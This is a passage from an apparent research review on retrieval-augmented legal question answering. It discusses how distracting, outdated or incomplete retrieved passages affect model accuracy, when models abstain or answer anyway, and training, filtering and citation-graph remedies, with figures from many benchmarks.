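With the revised settings, 14 random passages lowered each model's accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. With a differently worded prompt, only Qwen 2.5 improved, from 76.1% to 78.4%. Random passages therefore have little effect on these models' accuracy. Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the loss of accuracy from distracting passages, but only with the original settings and the two oldest models. Those settings had distorted the results for random passages, so they may have distorted the size of this loss too.

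Better evidence on distractors comes from Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage had no answer, and measured how likely it was to answer anyway:

$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

Here *q* is the question and *p* the passage. A score near 1 means that the passage almost always misled the model. Passages scoring above 0.8 counted as hard distractors and those below 0.2 as weak, and one of them was then added to the prompt beside the gold passage. Across seven models, a weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5. The accuracy of Llama 3.3, the largest model at 70 billion parameters, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor.

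Hard passages still lower the accuracy of a large model, Llama 3.3, by 5.9 points, but this figure doesn't measure how often the model encounters such passages. Each model had its own set of hard passages, chosen because they had already misled that model, and a larger model may be misled by fewer. For example, one invented passage about a Willie Nelson song scored 0.97 for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

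Plausible noise differs from random noise because it offers a rival answer. A random page from a fishing statute contains nothing that could pass for a breach deadline, whereas the Council's negotiating position contains "96 hours" in a sentence that looks like it states the deadline. Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write several types of distractor, and their results fit this explanation. On average, Llama 3.1 was misled most by passages that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer, such as "may have been", and least by passages that were only on a related topic. Legal collections contain many of the more misleading passages, since proposals, dissents and summaries of the losing side's argument all state rules that are not the law.

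Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down, and that adding a reranker made the top ones even more distracting. Better search puts the right passage in the prompt more often, but the wrong passages that come with it are also more convincing. A search for the deadline to sue for breach of contract would almost never return a fishing statute, so the finding that random text is harmless has little bearing on legal research.

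*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) is a partial exception, because it used harmless noise in a legal task. The researchers surrounded multiple-choice law questions with descriptions of scenery, or scattered the sentences of the question among them. They conclude that irrelevant text seems to affect performance in law as it does in other fields. But the filler was part of the question, as when a person without a lawyer includes irrelevant facts, so the result applies more to rambling questions than to bad search results.

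### Overruled and outdated law

A repealed rule is an extreme form of plausible noise because it was once the right answer, and the change that made it wrong is often in another document. The main benchmark on this subject is *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026), which has 6,294 claims in everyday language about US Supreme Court rulings. Each claim is supported by a valid case, refuted by one, or dependent on a ruling that the Court has since overruled.

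A language model wrote the claims from expert summaries of 3,299 cases. To find overruled claims, the researchers looked for similar claims from different cases that contradicted each other, and a second model used the dates to judge whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. They then checked that the later case had an outcome such as "reversed" or "remanded". This check is weak because those words describe what the Court did with the lower court's judgment, not whether it abandoned its own precedent. Human reviewers caught some of the resulting errors. They accepted 44 of the 59 overruled claims they examined (about 75%), compared with about 90% of the others.

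GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, gave the right verdict on 57.4% of the 500 test claims with web search and 60.0% without it. Putta and colleagues conclude that unrestricted search lowered performance by bringing in noisy cases without authority. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

The gap is 13 claims, 300 against 287. Both runs used the same claims, so the test of chance depends on how many claims only one run got right. If *b* is the number that GPT-4o got right only without search and *c* the number it got right only with search, the gap is significant at the usual 5% level if

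$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{13^2}{b+c}>3.84$$

This requires *b* + *c* to be 44 or less. The two runs would have to both be right or both be wrong on more than 91% of the claims, which is unlikely when the model fails 40% of the time. Neither score is much better than the 56.0% the model would get by answering "supported" every time, since 280 of the test claims are supported.

Another problem is that the prompt in both runs listed the valid cases and told GPT-4o to cite only those. Without search, the model had only the list and its memory. With search, it could find other cases, and citing one lowered its evidence score, which fell from 0.232 without search to 0.212 with it. The researchers give this as a main reason for the decline, but it doesn't explain the lower verdict accuracy, which depends only on the label. The test also can't show whether overruled law misled the model, because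 the published accuracy figures combine all three labels. Only 43 of the 500 claims are overruled, so one wrong answer changes accuracy within that group by 2.3 points.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a German study, is more informative because the right answer to each of its 312 questions depends on which version of the law applies. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful at the time, but a system that applies the rule that took effect that August will answer that the officer acted lawfully. Other questions depend on amendments made after a model's training ended.

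The researchers tested each model with no retrieval, with web search, and with a search of a database of old and new statutes that returned only versions in force on the date in the question. The table shows how often each model reached the right legal conclusion.

| Version of the law needed | Model | No retrieval (%) | Web search (%) | Search filtered by date (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer than the model's training | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
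| Newer than the model's training | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 |
| Older than the current law | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 |
| Older than the current law | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 |
| Older than the current law | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 |

Web search did worse than no retrieval for only one of the five models, ChatGPT-5.2, and by three questions out of 113. So the study doesn't support a general claim that searching the web makes legal answers worse. Web search was biased towards recent law, scoring 20 to 24 points higher on questions about events after October 2014 than on questions about earlier events. No other set-up showed a significant difference between the two periods.

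The filtered search did better in every row, but the date filter may not be the only reason. The database was also cleaner than the web, and the researchers had built the questions from the same source. When they removed the filter for some of the questions, leaving an ordinary RAG system that could return any version of a statute, accuracy dropped substantially, though they don't report by how much. This is the closest test so far of outdated law as noise. It also favours the view that preparation matters, because a filter like this works only if somebody has recorded when each version was in force.

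These questions overstate how often outdated law causes problems in everyday practice, because Prior and colleagues kept only questions whose answer changes with the version of the law, and most of a lawyer's questions don't depend on the version. Many of the questions they kept also have a yes-or-no answer, so a system can reach the right conclusion from the wrong law. ChatGPT-5.1 without retrieval was right 40% of the time on recent amendments, but none of its answers got full marks for reasoning.

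### An experiment that would settle the question

No legal study seems to have kept the questions and the correct passage the same while varying only the noise, using noise that lawyers actually encounter. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) shows how to do this outside law. It tests models on the same 2,766 problems in four conditions: no noise, a random document, an unrelated chat history, and a misleading passage written for the problem.

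A legal version could start with several hundred questions, each with one governing passage confirmed by lawyers. Each model would answer with that passage alone and then with five types of noise added: random law, a similar rule on a different subject, the same rule from another country, a repealed or overruled version, and a proposal or commentary. The amount of noise should vary, because most of the loss in the Chinese experiment came from the first two documents. Its position should vary too. With 18 distracting passages, Llama 2 scored 37.8% when the passage containing the answer was next to the question, 23.5% when it was furthest away and 18.0% when it was in the middle.

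Testing one, two, four or eight noisy passages, placed before or after the right one, would give 40 noisy conditions and one clean one. With 500 questions, that makes 20,500 answers per model. The differences may be small, so the number of questions matters. If two conditions give different results on 15% of the questions, about 470 questions are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. Detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,300.

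The passages should all be about the same length, so that the effect of a longer prompt isn't mistaken for the effect of misleading content. The repealed and foreign passages should be tested both with and without a line giving their country and dates. If accuracy falls without that line and recovers with it, the problem is how the passages are prepared. If it falls either way, the problem is the generator, and if it hardly falls, the effort should go into search. Lawyers marking the answers should also record whether each wrong answer repeats the added passage. For example, an answer of 96 hours would point to the proposal as the source, while an invented deadline of 48 hours would be the generator's own error.

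Tests should use current models. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o were already well behind the best available models when the Chinese and American studies appeared, so a legal team choosing a system in December 2026 can't tell from either study how much noisy passages would lower its own model's accuracy.

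## Whether models refuse when the retrieved law is incomplete

Most of the noise experiments kept the right passage in the prompt and added others around it, but in practice the right passage is often absent. For more than half of the questions in Kim and Lee's test, the search found none of the laws that the officials had cited. A system can then abstain, meaning it replies that its documents don't settle the question, and the user has to search again. If it answers anyway, the user may rely on a wrong answer and lose a lawsuit. Reliable abstention would keep most failed searches from leading to wrong legal advice. But Butler and Butler found that GPT-5.2 went beyond its passages far more often with the weaker retrievers than with the best one, which is a reason to doubt that generators abstain reliably.

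### When the passages are enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali's weekend train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

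Software can apply this definition while a system is running, because doing so doesn't require knowing the right answer. But text can be sufficient under this definition and still be wrong. For the data breach question, the Council's negotiating position on its own is sufficient context for the wrong answer, 96 hours. If Article 33 is retrieved too, without labels showing which text is in force, the context becomes contradictory and therefore insufficient.

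Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer each question, and it matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. They then sorted questions from three general benchmarks by this judgment and compared models from 2024. The larger models did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Retrieval also made them abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, and GPT-4o's fell from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of that drop is desirable, because the documents contained many of the answers. Joren and colleagues suspect that models also become more confident whenever they are given any text.

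When the retrieved text was insufficient, models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases, by recalling the answer, inferring it, or guessing correctly on a yes-or-no question. A system that refused in every such case would lose those correct answers. In law, though, a correct answer from memory leaves the lawyer with nothing to cite.

### A definition in another law

Retrieval from statutes often returns insufficient context, because one provision depends on another. South Korean fire-safety law, for example, has four levels. An act sets general duties, an enforcement decree and an enforcement rule add detail, and technical standards give the measurements. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchFireSafety, a benchmark built from 131 of these laws and regulations, split into 4,467 provisions. The benchmark also includes 876 questions that people sent to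 the National Fire Agency through a government petition website, with the officials' replies.

One person asked whether the open-air corridor on a second floor of 1,015 square metres counts towards the floor area. Korean law treats a floor as "windowless" if its usable openings add up to no more than 1/30 of its floor area, about 34 square metres here, and requires windowless floors to have extensive equipment such as sprinklers. A search finds Article 2 of the fire-safety decree, which defines a windowless floor. But Article 2 relies on Article 119 of the decree under the Building Act for how to calculate the area, and Article 119 measures each floor to the centrelines of its walls and columns. The relevant sentence of Article 119 mentions neither fire nor windows, so a search for the person's words is unlikely to rank it highly.

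Because Article 2 names Article 119, software can follow the reference. Chae and colleagues recorded every such reference in a citation graph, in which each provision is a point and each citation a link. Most links came from hyperlinks on the official legal website, and a program detected unlinked phrases such as "the preceding Article". The system starts with the 15 provisions that an embedding search ranks highest, called seeds, and gives a bonus to each provision *n* that a seed *s* cites:

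$$B(n)=\frac{1}{L(n)}\sum_{s}\mathbb{I}(s\to n)\,\frac{\text{Sim}(s)}{L(s)}\qquad L(x)=\log(\deg(x)+1)$$

$$\text{Score}(n)=\text{Sim}(n)+\beta\,B(n)\,\bigl(1-\text{Sim}(n)\bigr)$$

Sim is the embedding search score, and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if *s* cites *n* and 0 otherwise. The term deg counts a seed's outgoing links or a candidate's incoming links from the whole collection. Dividing by *L* therefore reduces the bonus when the seed cites many provisions or many provisions cite the candidate. The factor 1 − Sim(*n*) gives most of the bonus to provisions that the search ranked low. The weight β is 0.3.

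Suppose, with invented scores, that Article 2 has a similarity of 0.80 and cites three provisions, while Article 119 has a similarity of 0.50 and seven provisions cite it. With natural logarithms, the two values of *L* are 1.39 and 2.08, so the bonus is 0.80 / (1.39 × 2.08), or 0.28. The score of Article 119 rises from 0.50 to 0.54, which could move it above several articles with similar scores. If 99 provisions cited it instead of seven, its score would rise only to 0.52.

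The table shows recall on the real questions among the top 10 and top 50 results.

| Retriever | Top 10 (%) | Top 10 with links (%) | Top 50 (%) | Top 50 with links (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23.4 | not tested | 40.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Emb-0.6B | 48.7 | 53.3 | 69.0 | 73.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| BGE-M3 with further training | 57.3 | 58.4 | 75.2 | 76.3 |

Adding links improved retrieval at ten results by 4.6 points for the smaller embedding model but only 0.9 for BGE-M3. Chae and colleagues call the gains from the graph substantial, which fits the smaller model's result better than BGE-M3's. Training BGE-M3 on 13,331 fire-safety questions gained 3.5 points, nearly four times as much as adding links. The real questions have only 1.5 relevant provisions on average, so many of them probably don't depend on a link. Even the best set-up missed about 42% of the relevant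 provisions at ten results, so models answering from these results would regularly have incomplete law.

The same structure exists in other countries. *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (2026) maps 58 German federal codes and finds 22,000 cross-references within them. *ViHERMES* (Nguyen et al., 2026) points out that answering a question about Vietnamese healthcare regulation may require tracing a chain of amendments and combining clauses from several documents.

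### Withholding the second document

To test abstention, Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions, so that a reader would need both to answer. They discarded 1,076 questions that could be answered from the first provision alone and 58 that could not be answered even with both. They also removed badly formed questions, leaving 3,395 of the original 5,091.

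One question, based on the provisions from the corridor case, is which definition of floor area applies when checking whether the openings stay within 1/30 of it. The options are the outermost exterior dimensions, the centrelines of walls and columns, the usable interior without walls and shafts, the sum of the rooms on the interior finish plan, and "Cannot be answered with the given information". The centrelines are correct when the prompt includes both provisions. When it includes only Article 2, the last option is correct, because Article 2 refers to the definition without containing it. The prompt told the models to use only the documents provided and to choose the last option if those documents didn't contain the answer.

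| Model | Both provisions: correct (%) | Both: wrong (%) | Both: abstained (%) | One provision: abstained, as it should (%) | One: answered anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 1.3 | 13.4 | 72.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.1 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 84.5 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 43.0 | 57.0 |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 81.7 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 52.3 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5 | 14.9 | 5.7 | 51.3 | 48.7 |

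Qwen3-32B was the most accurate model when it had both provisions, but it answered almost half of the questions it should have declined. A buyer who compared the models only on their accuracy with complete documents would have ranked it just above GPT-4o and missed the difference in abstention.

Chae and colleagues also trained the two Qwen3 models further on legal text. This raised the models' accuracy without documents and with both provisions, but they abstained less often when one provision was missing. The researchers think legal training makes a model more fluent and more willing to commit to an answer. If so, a firm that adapts a general model to law could make the model's unsupported answers more frequent and more convincing.

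### What the test counts as a failure

Another explanation for the result on legal training is that the models had learned the missing law. When a provision is missing, the test counts any answer as a hallucination, even if it is legally correct. A model that saw only Article 2 and chose the centrelines from memory would be right about the floor area and still fail. Without any documents, GPT-4o picked the right option 66.6% of the time and Qwen3-32B 60.5%. Further training on legal text raised accuracy without documents, so it may have made such cases more common. Chae and colleagues don't separate the correct answers from the false ones. Answering from memory did break the prompt's instructions, but it is less dangerous than telling a building owner the wrong law. The evidence therefore only suggests that legal training weakens abstention, and it comes from one training run on each of two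 models.

The questions are also tidier than real ones. GPT-4o wrote them, which may have given it an advantage, and each has a single missing piece that the remaining text names. On the real petition questions, which required written answers, GPT-4o's replies matched the officials' 59.0% of the time with the right provisions and 44.0% with the top five search results. GPT-4o also judged the replies, and human raters found it somewhat too strict. Even so, the 85.2% accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to written advice, and Chae and colleagues didn't repeat the withholding test on the real questions.

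The visible escape option probably made abstention easier. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had models write their answers instead. For each of the 100 questions from Butler and Butler's criminal law manual, they removed the passage that answers it and its neighbours in the same part of the manual, then supplied ten other passages. Four open models, with 14 billion to 744 billion parameters, refused 95.0% of the time when the ten passages were random, but only 74.0% when BM25 had chosen them and 73.8% when an embedding model had. Some of the attempted answers may have been sound, because other parts of the manual can also contain the answer, but this less easily explains the gap of about 21 points between random and similar passages.

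Similar passages also made the models refuse questions when they had the right passage. When that passage was present on its own, the models attempted an answer 81.2% of the time, and 67.2% of all their responses were correct, complete and fully supported. With the most harmful set of distractors, these figures fell to 70.2% and 54.5%. The 11-point drop in attempts accounts for most of the 12.7-point drop in the second figure, although Franzone and colleagues attribute most of that drop to poorer answers.

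### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the Qwen3 models from 2025, so their results could be out of date. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, April 2026) tested later systems on unemployment benefit claims in Colorado, giving every system the relevant statutes and official guidance. The researchers withheld one to four facts that the law requires from 56% of the 250 questions, so the right response to those questions was to defer the decision. The questions lacked facts about the claimant rather than legal provisions, but the generator had to notice a gap in the same way.

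With an ordinary prompt that asked for a clear determination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 deferred in 8% of the incomplete cases, Gemini 3 in 15% and GPT 5.2 in 30%. Claude wrongly declared 68% of the claimants in these cases ineligible, although no case contained a disqualifying fact. GPT 5.2 deferred in 70% of cases with four facts missing but deferred much less often when fewer were missing. This matters for linked statutes, where the only gap may be one missing definition.

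Models deferred more often when the prompt told them to look for missing facts and to answer "inconclusive" if they found any. With this prompt, GPT 5.2 deferred in 90% of incomplete cases, Gemini 3 in 65% and Claude in 44%. The low rates with the ordinary prompt are therefore partly due to its asking for a decision. Chae's models had more favourable conditions because they were given both an instruction and a visible option to defer.

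The most recent legal test, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026), uses excerpts from American judgments in which a court cites an earlier case and summarizes its holding, the point of law that case decided. Demir removed the summary and had models choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, a similar holding from another case replaced the right one, so the correct answer was "none of the listed holdings". Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a holding in 37.8% of these items, GPT-6 Luna in 67.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81.1%.

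These models are recent, but they are mostly their makers' cheaper ones, and Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none. The task is also hard. The best model scored only 88.2% when the right holding was always on the list, so some wrong picks must come from confusing similar holdings rather than from failing to abstain. The study does show that models released in 2026 can still choose a holding when they should abstain.

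A larger comparison outside law had similar results. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about features of the video game Minecraft, some of which the developers had added after the date of the documents the models could search. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model abstained when it lacked the answer. A single search raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. Letting the models request up to two more rounds of searching lowered it to 46.4% and improved accuracy by less than one point. This drop is relevant to the citation graph, which also retrieves more related text. Chae and colleagues tested their graph search and abstention separately, so their results don't show whether better-linked passages make a generator more likely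 to answer when the crucial one is still missing.

Thakur and colleagues did not count a reply as an abstention if it denied the question's premise. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist, but it was newer than the documents. A legal tool with an outdated database could likewise tell a user that last month's statute does not exist. Denying the premise was the right response to the false-premise questions that Das and colleagues used. The retrieved passages may look much the same whether the premise is false or the documents are out of date, so a cautious system would reply that it found no such rule in its documents and give the date of its collection.

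The results depend partly on whether researchers count these denials as abstentions. The judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a widely cited general test, counts pointing out problems with the question as abstaining. When Thakur and colleagues also counted denials as abstentions, their findings on release date and step-by-step reasoning changed, but their findings on retrieval held. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* repeats AbstentionBench's claim that training models to reason lowers abstention by 24% on average, but this result may depend partly on the scoring.

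### What refusing too often costs

A system can avoid giving wrong advice by refusing every question, but then it is useless. The stricter instructions that raised GPT 5.2's deferral rate from 30% to 90% also cut its accuracy on complete cases from 85% to 68%. Demir found the same tradeoff when comparing models. Jev, the most cautious model, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the items without a correct one, but it also abstained on 26.2% of the items that had one.

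Demir scores this trade-off as *k* × wrong citations + needless reviews, where *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review by a person. Nobody has measured *k* for legal work, but the formula shows why the mix of complete and incomplete cases matters. Suppose that all of GPT 5.2's lost accuracy on complete cases consists of needless deferrals. If half of 100 cases are incomplete, the stricter instructions prevent 30 premature decisions and add eight or nine needless deferrals, a clear gain. If only five are incomplete, the instructions prevent three premature decisions and add 16 needless deferrals, so they are worth using only if a premature decision is more than about five times as bad as a needless deferral.

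A delay leaves a benefits claimant without money for weeks, and a false denial can mean losing it altogether. In legal research, a needless refusal usually wastes a few minutes. A public agency and a law firm could therefore reasonably want different settings for the same model.

Deferring more often doesn't always make a model less accurate on complete cases, however. With the stricter instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 deferred more often and its accuracy on complete cases rose from 84% to 90%. Afane and colleagues then split the work into steps. The model lists what the law requires, checks each item against the facts, and reviews its own check. This method scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. They had written the cases from the same official guidance that supplied the lists, so the method may do less well where no such guidance exists.

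### When an exception is missing

In all these tests, a careful reader could notice that something is missing from the retrieved text. Article 2 names the missing provision, and an unemployment claim without a reason for dismissal is obviously incomplete. A missing exception is harder to notice. When software splits a statute badly, as it did with the German rule on minors who run a business, a rule and its exception can end up in different passages. If a system retrieves only the rule, the text seems complete. It would count as sufficient under Joren's definition because a plausible answer follows from it, so a model that always answered when the text was sufficient would mislead the user.

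*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a test in which the retrieved text omits a controlling exception, and the system should avoid overbroad claims and flag the limits of its search. However, a generator can't identify which exception is missing, and readers would soon ignore a warning attached to every answer. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tests whether models can check legal claims against sources and finds that skill at spotting contradictions doesn't reliably carry over to noticing missing support.

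The citation graph could help here, but Chae and colleagues' formula gives a bonus only to provisions that the retrieved text cites. An exception is often in a later section or another statute that cites the rule, so it would get no bonus. Following citations backwards would find the exception, along with every other provision that cites the rule, which could be hundreds for a heavily cited article.

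## Whether training, filtering or stronger models solve the problem

Legal searches return irrelevant passages along with the right law. Developers can train the generator to ignore those passages or add software that removes them first. Both take work, so a law firm might reasonably ask whether it would do better to buy a newer model instead.

### Training a generator on bad passages

In *Lawyer LLaMA*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2023) adapted an open model to Chinese law and put the three articles of law that a retriever ranked highest into each prompt. The model tended to quote all three, relevant or not. In one example, a user asks whether they must support a stepdaughter. Two of the articles cover the duties of parents and step-parents, and the third covers adopting a stepchild. An answer that uses all three makes support depend on the biological parents' consent, which is a condition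 for adoption, not for support.

Huang and colleagues mixed irrelevant articles into the training examples and added a warning to the prompt that some articles might be irrelevant. Three annotators with legal backgrounds then judged answers to 37 real questions, mostly about marriage and family. They marked 26.1% of answers as redundant when the model had trained only on relevant articles, nearly double the share when it had trained on the mix. If each annotator judged every answer, that is 29 of 111 verdicts, compared with about 15. The annotators looked for unnecessary articles, but nobody checked whether the model trained on the mix had also started to ignore articles it needed.

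Outside law, *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal as a model whose answers improve with relevant passages and do not get worse with irrelevant ones. The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions paired in equal shares with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage found for a different question. For comparison, they trained the same model without passages and with top results only. The table shows how many points higher the model with mixed training scored than each of these, averaged over their tests.

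| Passage in the prompt at test time | Gain over training without passages | Gain over training with top results only |
|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Passage found for a different question | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Mixing bad passages into training improved results by 3.2 points when the test passage was random, but by almost nothing when it was a weaker result for the right question. Newer models mostly ignore random text, so the evidence for this kind of training is strongest for the noise that matters least in law.

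*Lost in the Noise* includes a harder test, with passages written to mislead. Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy examples lowered the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 24.6 to 16.7 across 11 tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output instead of giving it examples to copy, raised the score to 31.5 when the reward depended only on the answer, and to 33.4 when the model also earned a reward for picking out the helpful information. But on the three tests that involve answering from documents, the best method gained only three or four points. Adding the misleading passages had lowered a sister model's scores on the same tests by between 21 and 54 points.

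The newest legal study, *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), had a language model write training questions from German statutes. The simple version used one prompt for all the questions. In the graded version, the questions ranged from looking up a clause to applying several provisions to an invented dispute, and a second model removed unsupported or repetitive ones, leaving 23,905 of 31,777. One test used German legal web pages full of tangents and leftover formatting, and another used the text of the Civil Code. The table shows the share of open questions each model answered correctly.

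| Model | Extra training | Noisy web documents (%) | Civil Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simple questions | 35.4 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Graded questions | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Simple questions | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Graded questions | 54.5 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | None | 77.2 | 74.7 |

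Bashir and colleagues take the gains on the web documents, 12 and 16 points, as a sign that the trained models would also do better with imperfect search results. They may be right, but the training text contained no distractors, and the gains on the clean Civil Code were larger, at 20 and 40 points. The models probably learned German law, which helped them on both. Showing that they had learned to ignore noise would require comparing their answers to the same web questions with and without the clutter. GPT-5 had no legal training and still led by about 22 points on the noisy documents. Legal training may also have a drawback, since the Korean fire-safety models abstained less often after it.

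Some researchers hope to teach a model the law so well that it needs no retrieved passages, which would remove retrieval noise. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, trained a model on about 16,000 questions about Chinese law. They then repeatedly had it answer questions, checked the statutes it cited, and trained it to prefer the reference answers to its own faulty ones. They dropped questions it had mastered from later rounds. The trained model beat GPT-4o, but only 38.4% of the statutes it cited had the right name, number and content, so a lawyer could not rely on its citations.

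Big publishers can afford to train much larger models. In *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, Hron and Schwarz (2026), who lead the company's technology and AI research, report that its model is competitive with Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5 across a range of legal and general benchmarks. Such a ranking can't show whether the model is any better at rejecting a clause from the wrong contract.

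### Removing passages before the generator reads them

The simplest filter is to give the model fewer passages. The retriever for Lawyer LLaMA found 80.7% of the needed articles when it returned three articles per question and 54.3% when it returned one. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because some questions need up to three articles.

A reranker makes a short list safer only if it can tell good legal passages from merely similar ones. Rampisela and colleagues tried three rerankers, and none could do this.

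A relevance check judges each passage or answer separately. Yoran and colleagues had Llama 2 answer every question with and without the retrieved passages. A small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another then checked whether the answer given with the passages followed from them. If it did, the system used that answer, and otherwise it used the answer from memory. With this check, accuracy never fell below the level without retrieval, but retrieval also helped much less. The researchers examined up to 25 questions per dataset where the checker had rejected passages that led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the checker was wrong because the answer did follow from the passages.

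This design suits trivia better than law. The Council's negotiating position supports an answer of 96 hours, so the checker would approve that answer. The fallback is also weak, because even strong models have memorized too little law to answer research questions without documents.

Suppose a search finds the needed passage for 80 of 100 questions. The generator is right 70% of the time when it gets that passage with distractors, 80% when it gets the passage alone, and 20% when the passage is missing. A filter removes all the distractors but sometimes removes the needed passage too.

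| Filter | Questions with the needed passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 |
| Keeps the needed passage every time | 80 | 68 |
| Keeps it 90% of the time | 72 | 63 |
| Keeps it 80% of the time | 64 | 58 |

The filter that keeps the passage 80% of the time removes every distractor and still leaves the user worse off. To find the break-even point, let *r* be the share of needed passages that the filter keeps, and let *a* be the accuracy with the needed passage and distractors, with that passage alone, or without it. The filter helps if

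$$r>\frac{a_{\text{noisy}}-a_{\text{missing}}}{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{missing}}}$$

Here that is (70 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 83%. The search's success rate cancels out because the filter can only help or hurt on questions where the search found the passage.

The threshold varies widely across the measured results. With Qwen3-8B's scores in the Chinese criminal cases, a filter that removed all six distractors would break even if it kept the correct articles 28% of the time. Llama 3.3, a much larger model, lost about six points to a hard distractor. If it would score 20% without the right passage, a filter would have to keep that passage 90% of the time. As generators improve, they lose less to distractors, so a filter has to keep the right passage more often to be worth using. The formula also counts all failures equally. If a generator abstains when the passage is missing but gives wrong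 advice when a distractor misleads it, a filter could be worth using below the threshold.

An incomplete answer list, like the one Zhao and colleagues started with, makes *r* misleading, because a filter can discard good judgments that aren't on the list without lowering its score.

Another approach checks whether a law applies instead of whether it looks relevant. The Auditor in LegalGraphRAG does this with yes-or-no questions, and LexGuard, the system in *Which Changes Matter?*, checks the facts and the candidate statutes against rules written in formal logic. When the researchers added legally irrelevant distractions to cases, LexGuard kept its correct answers more often than models with improved prompts. Asking a model to reason step by step or giving it worked examples helped only slightly. But if someone translates a statute into formal logic wrongly, the system will reject it in every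 case where it should apply.

Better labelling, such as the summaries that Reuter and colleagues added to contract passages, avoids the trade-off because it discards nothing.

### Putting everything in the prompt

A model that can read a million tokens doesn't need a filter or, for small collections, a search. Thomson Reuters (2025) reported that in its internal tests, giving the model a full document generally beat RAG for tasks about that document, but the company kept RAG for tasks that search a repository. Using full documents also keeps rules with their exceptions and preserves the parties' names, both of which can be lost when documents are split badly.

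Giving a model all the text works only if the text fits in its context window. Dou and Xu, who test models on summarising legal case files, report that a single case can run to dozens of documents and between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens. If its sections average 140 tokens, the whole German Civil Code comes to about 336,000 tokens and would fit. But the 472,000 paragraphs that Rampisela and colleagues searched would come to some 47 million tokens, even at 100 each.

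If the whole Civil Code fits in the prompt, the generator is sure to receive the right section, but because nothing is filtered out, it also receives every section that resembles it. The six distractors in the Chinese experiment came from a code of 452 articles, and none of the studies covered here put the full code in the prompt for comparison.

### Models that search again

Unlike a single search, an agent can fetch another law that a passage refers to, or check whether a later court overruled an old case. A capable agent might make much of the evidence on noise obsolete. Many of the legal studies used GPT-4o, GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two generators in the Butlers' experiment, was among the strongest models in early 2026. By November it ranked 67th out of 91 on a legal research test run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI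 systems.

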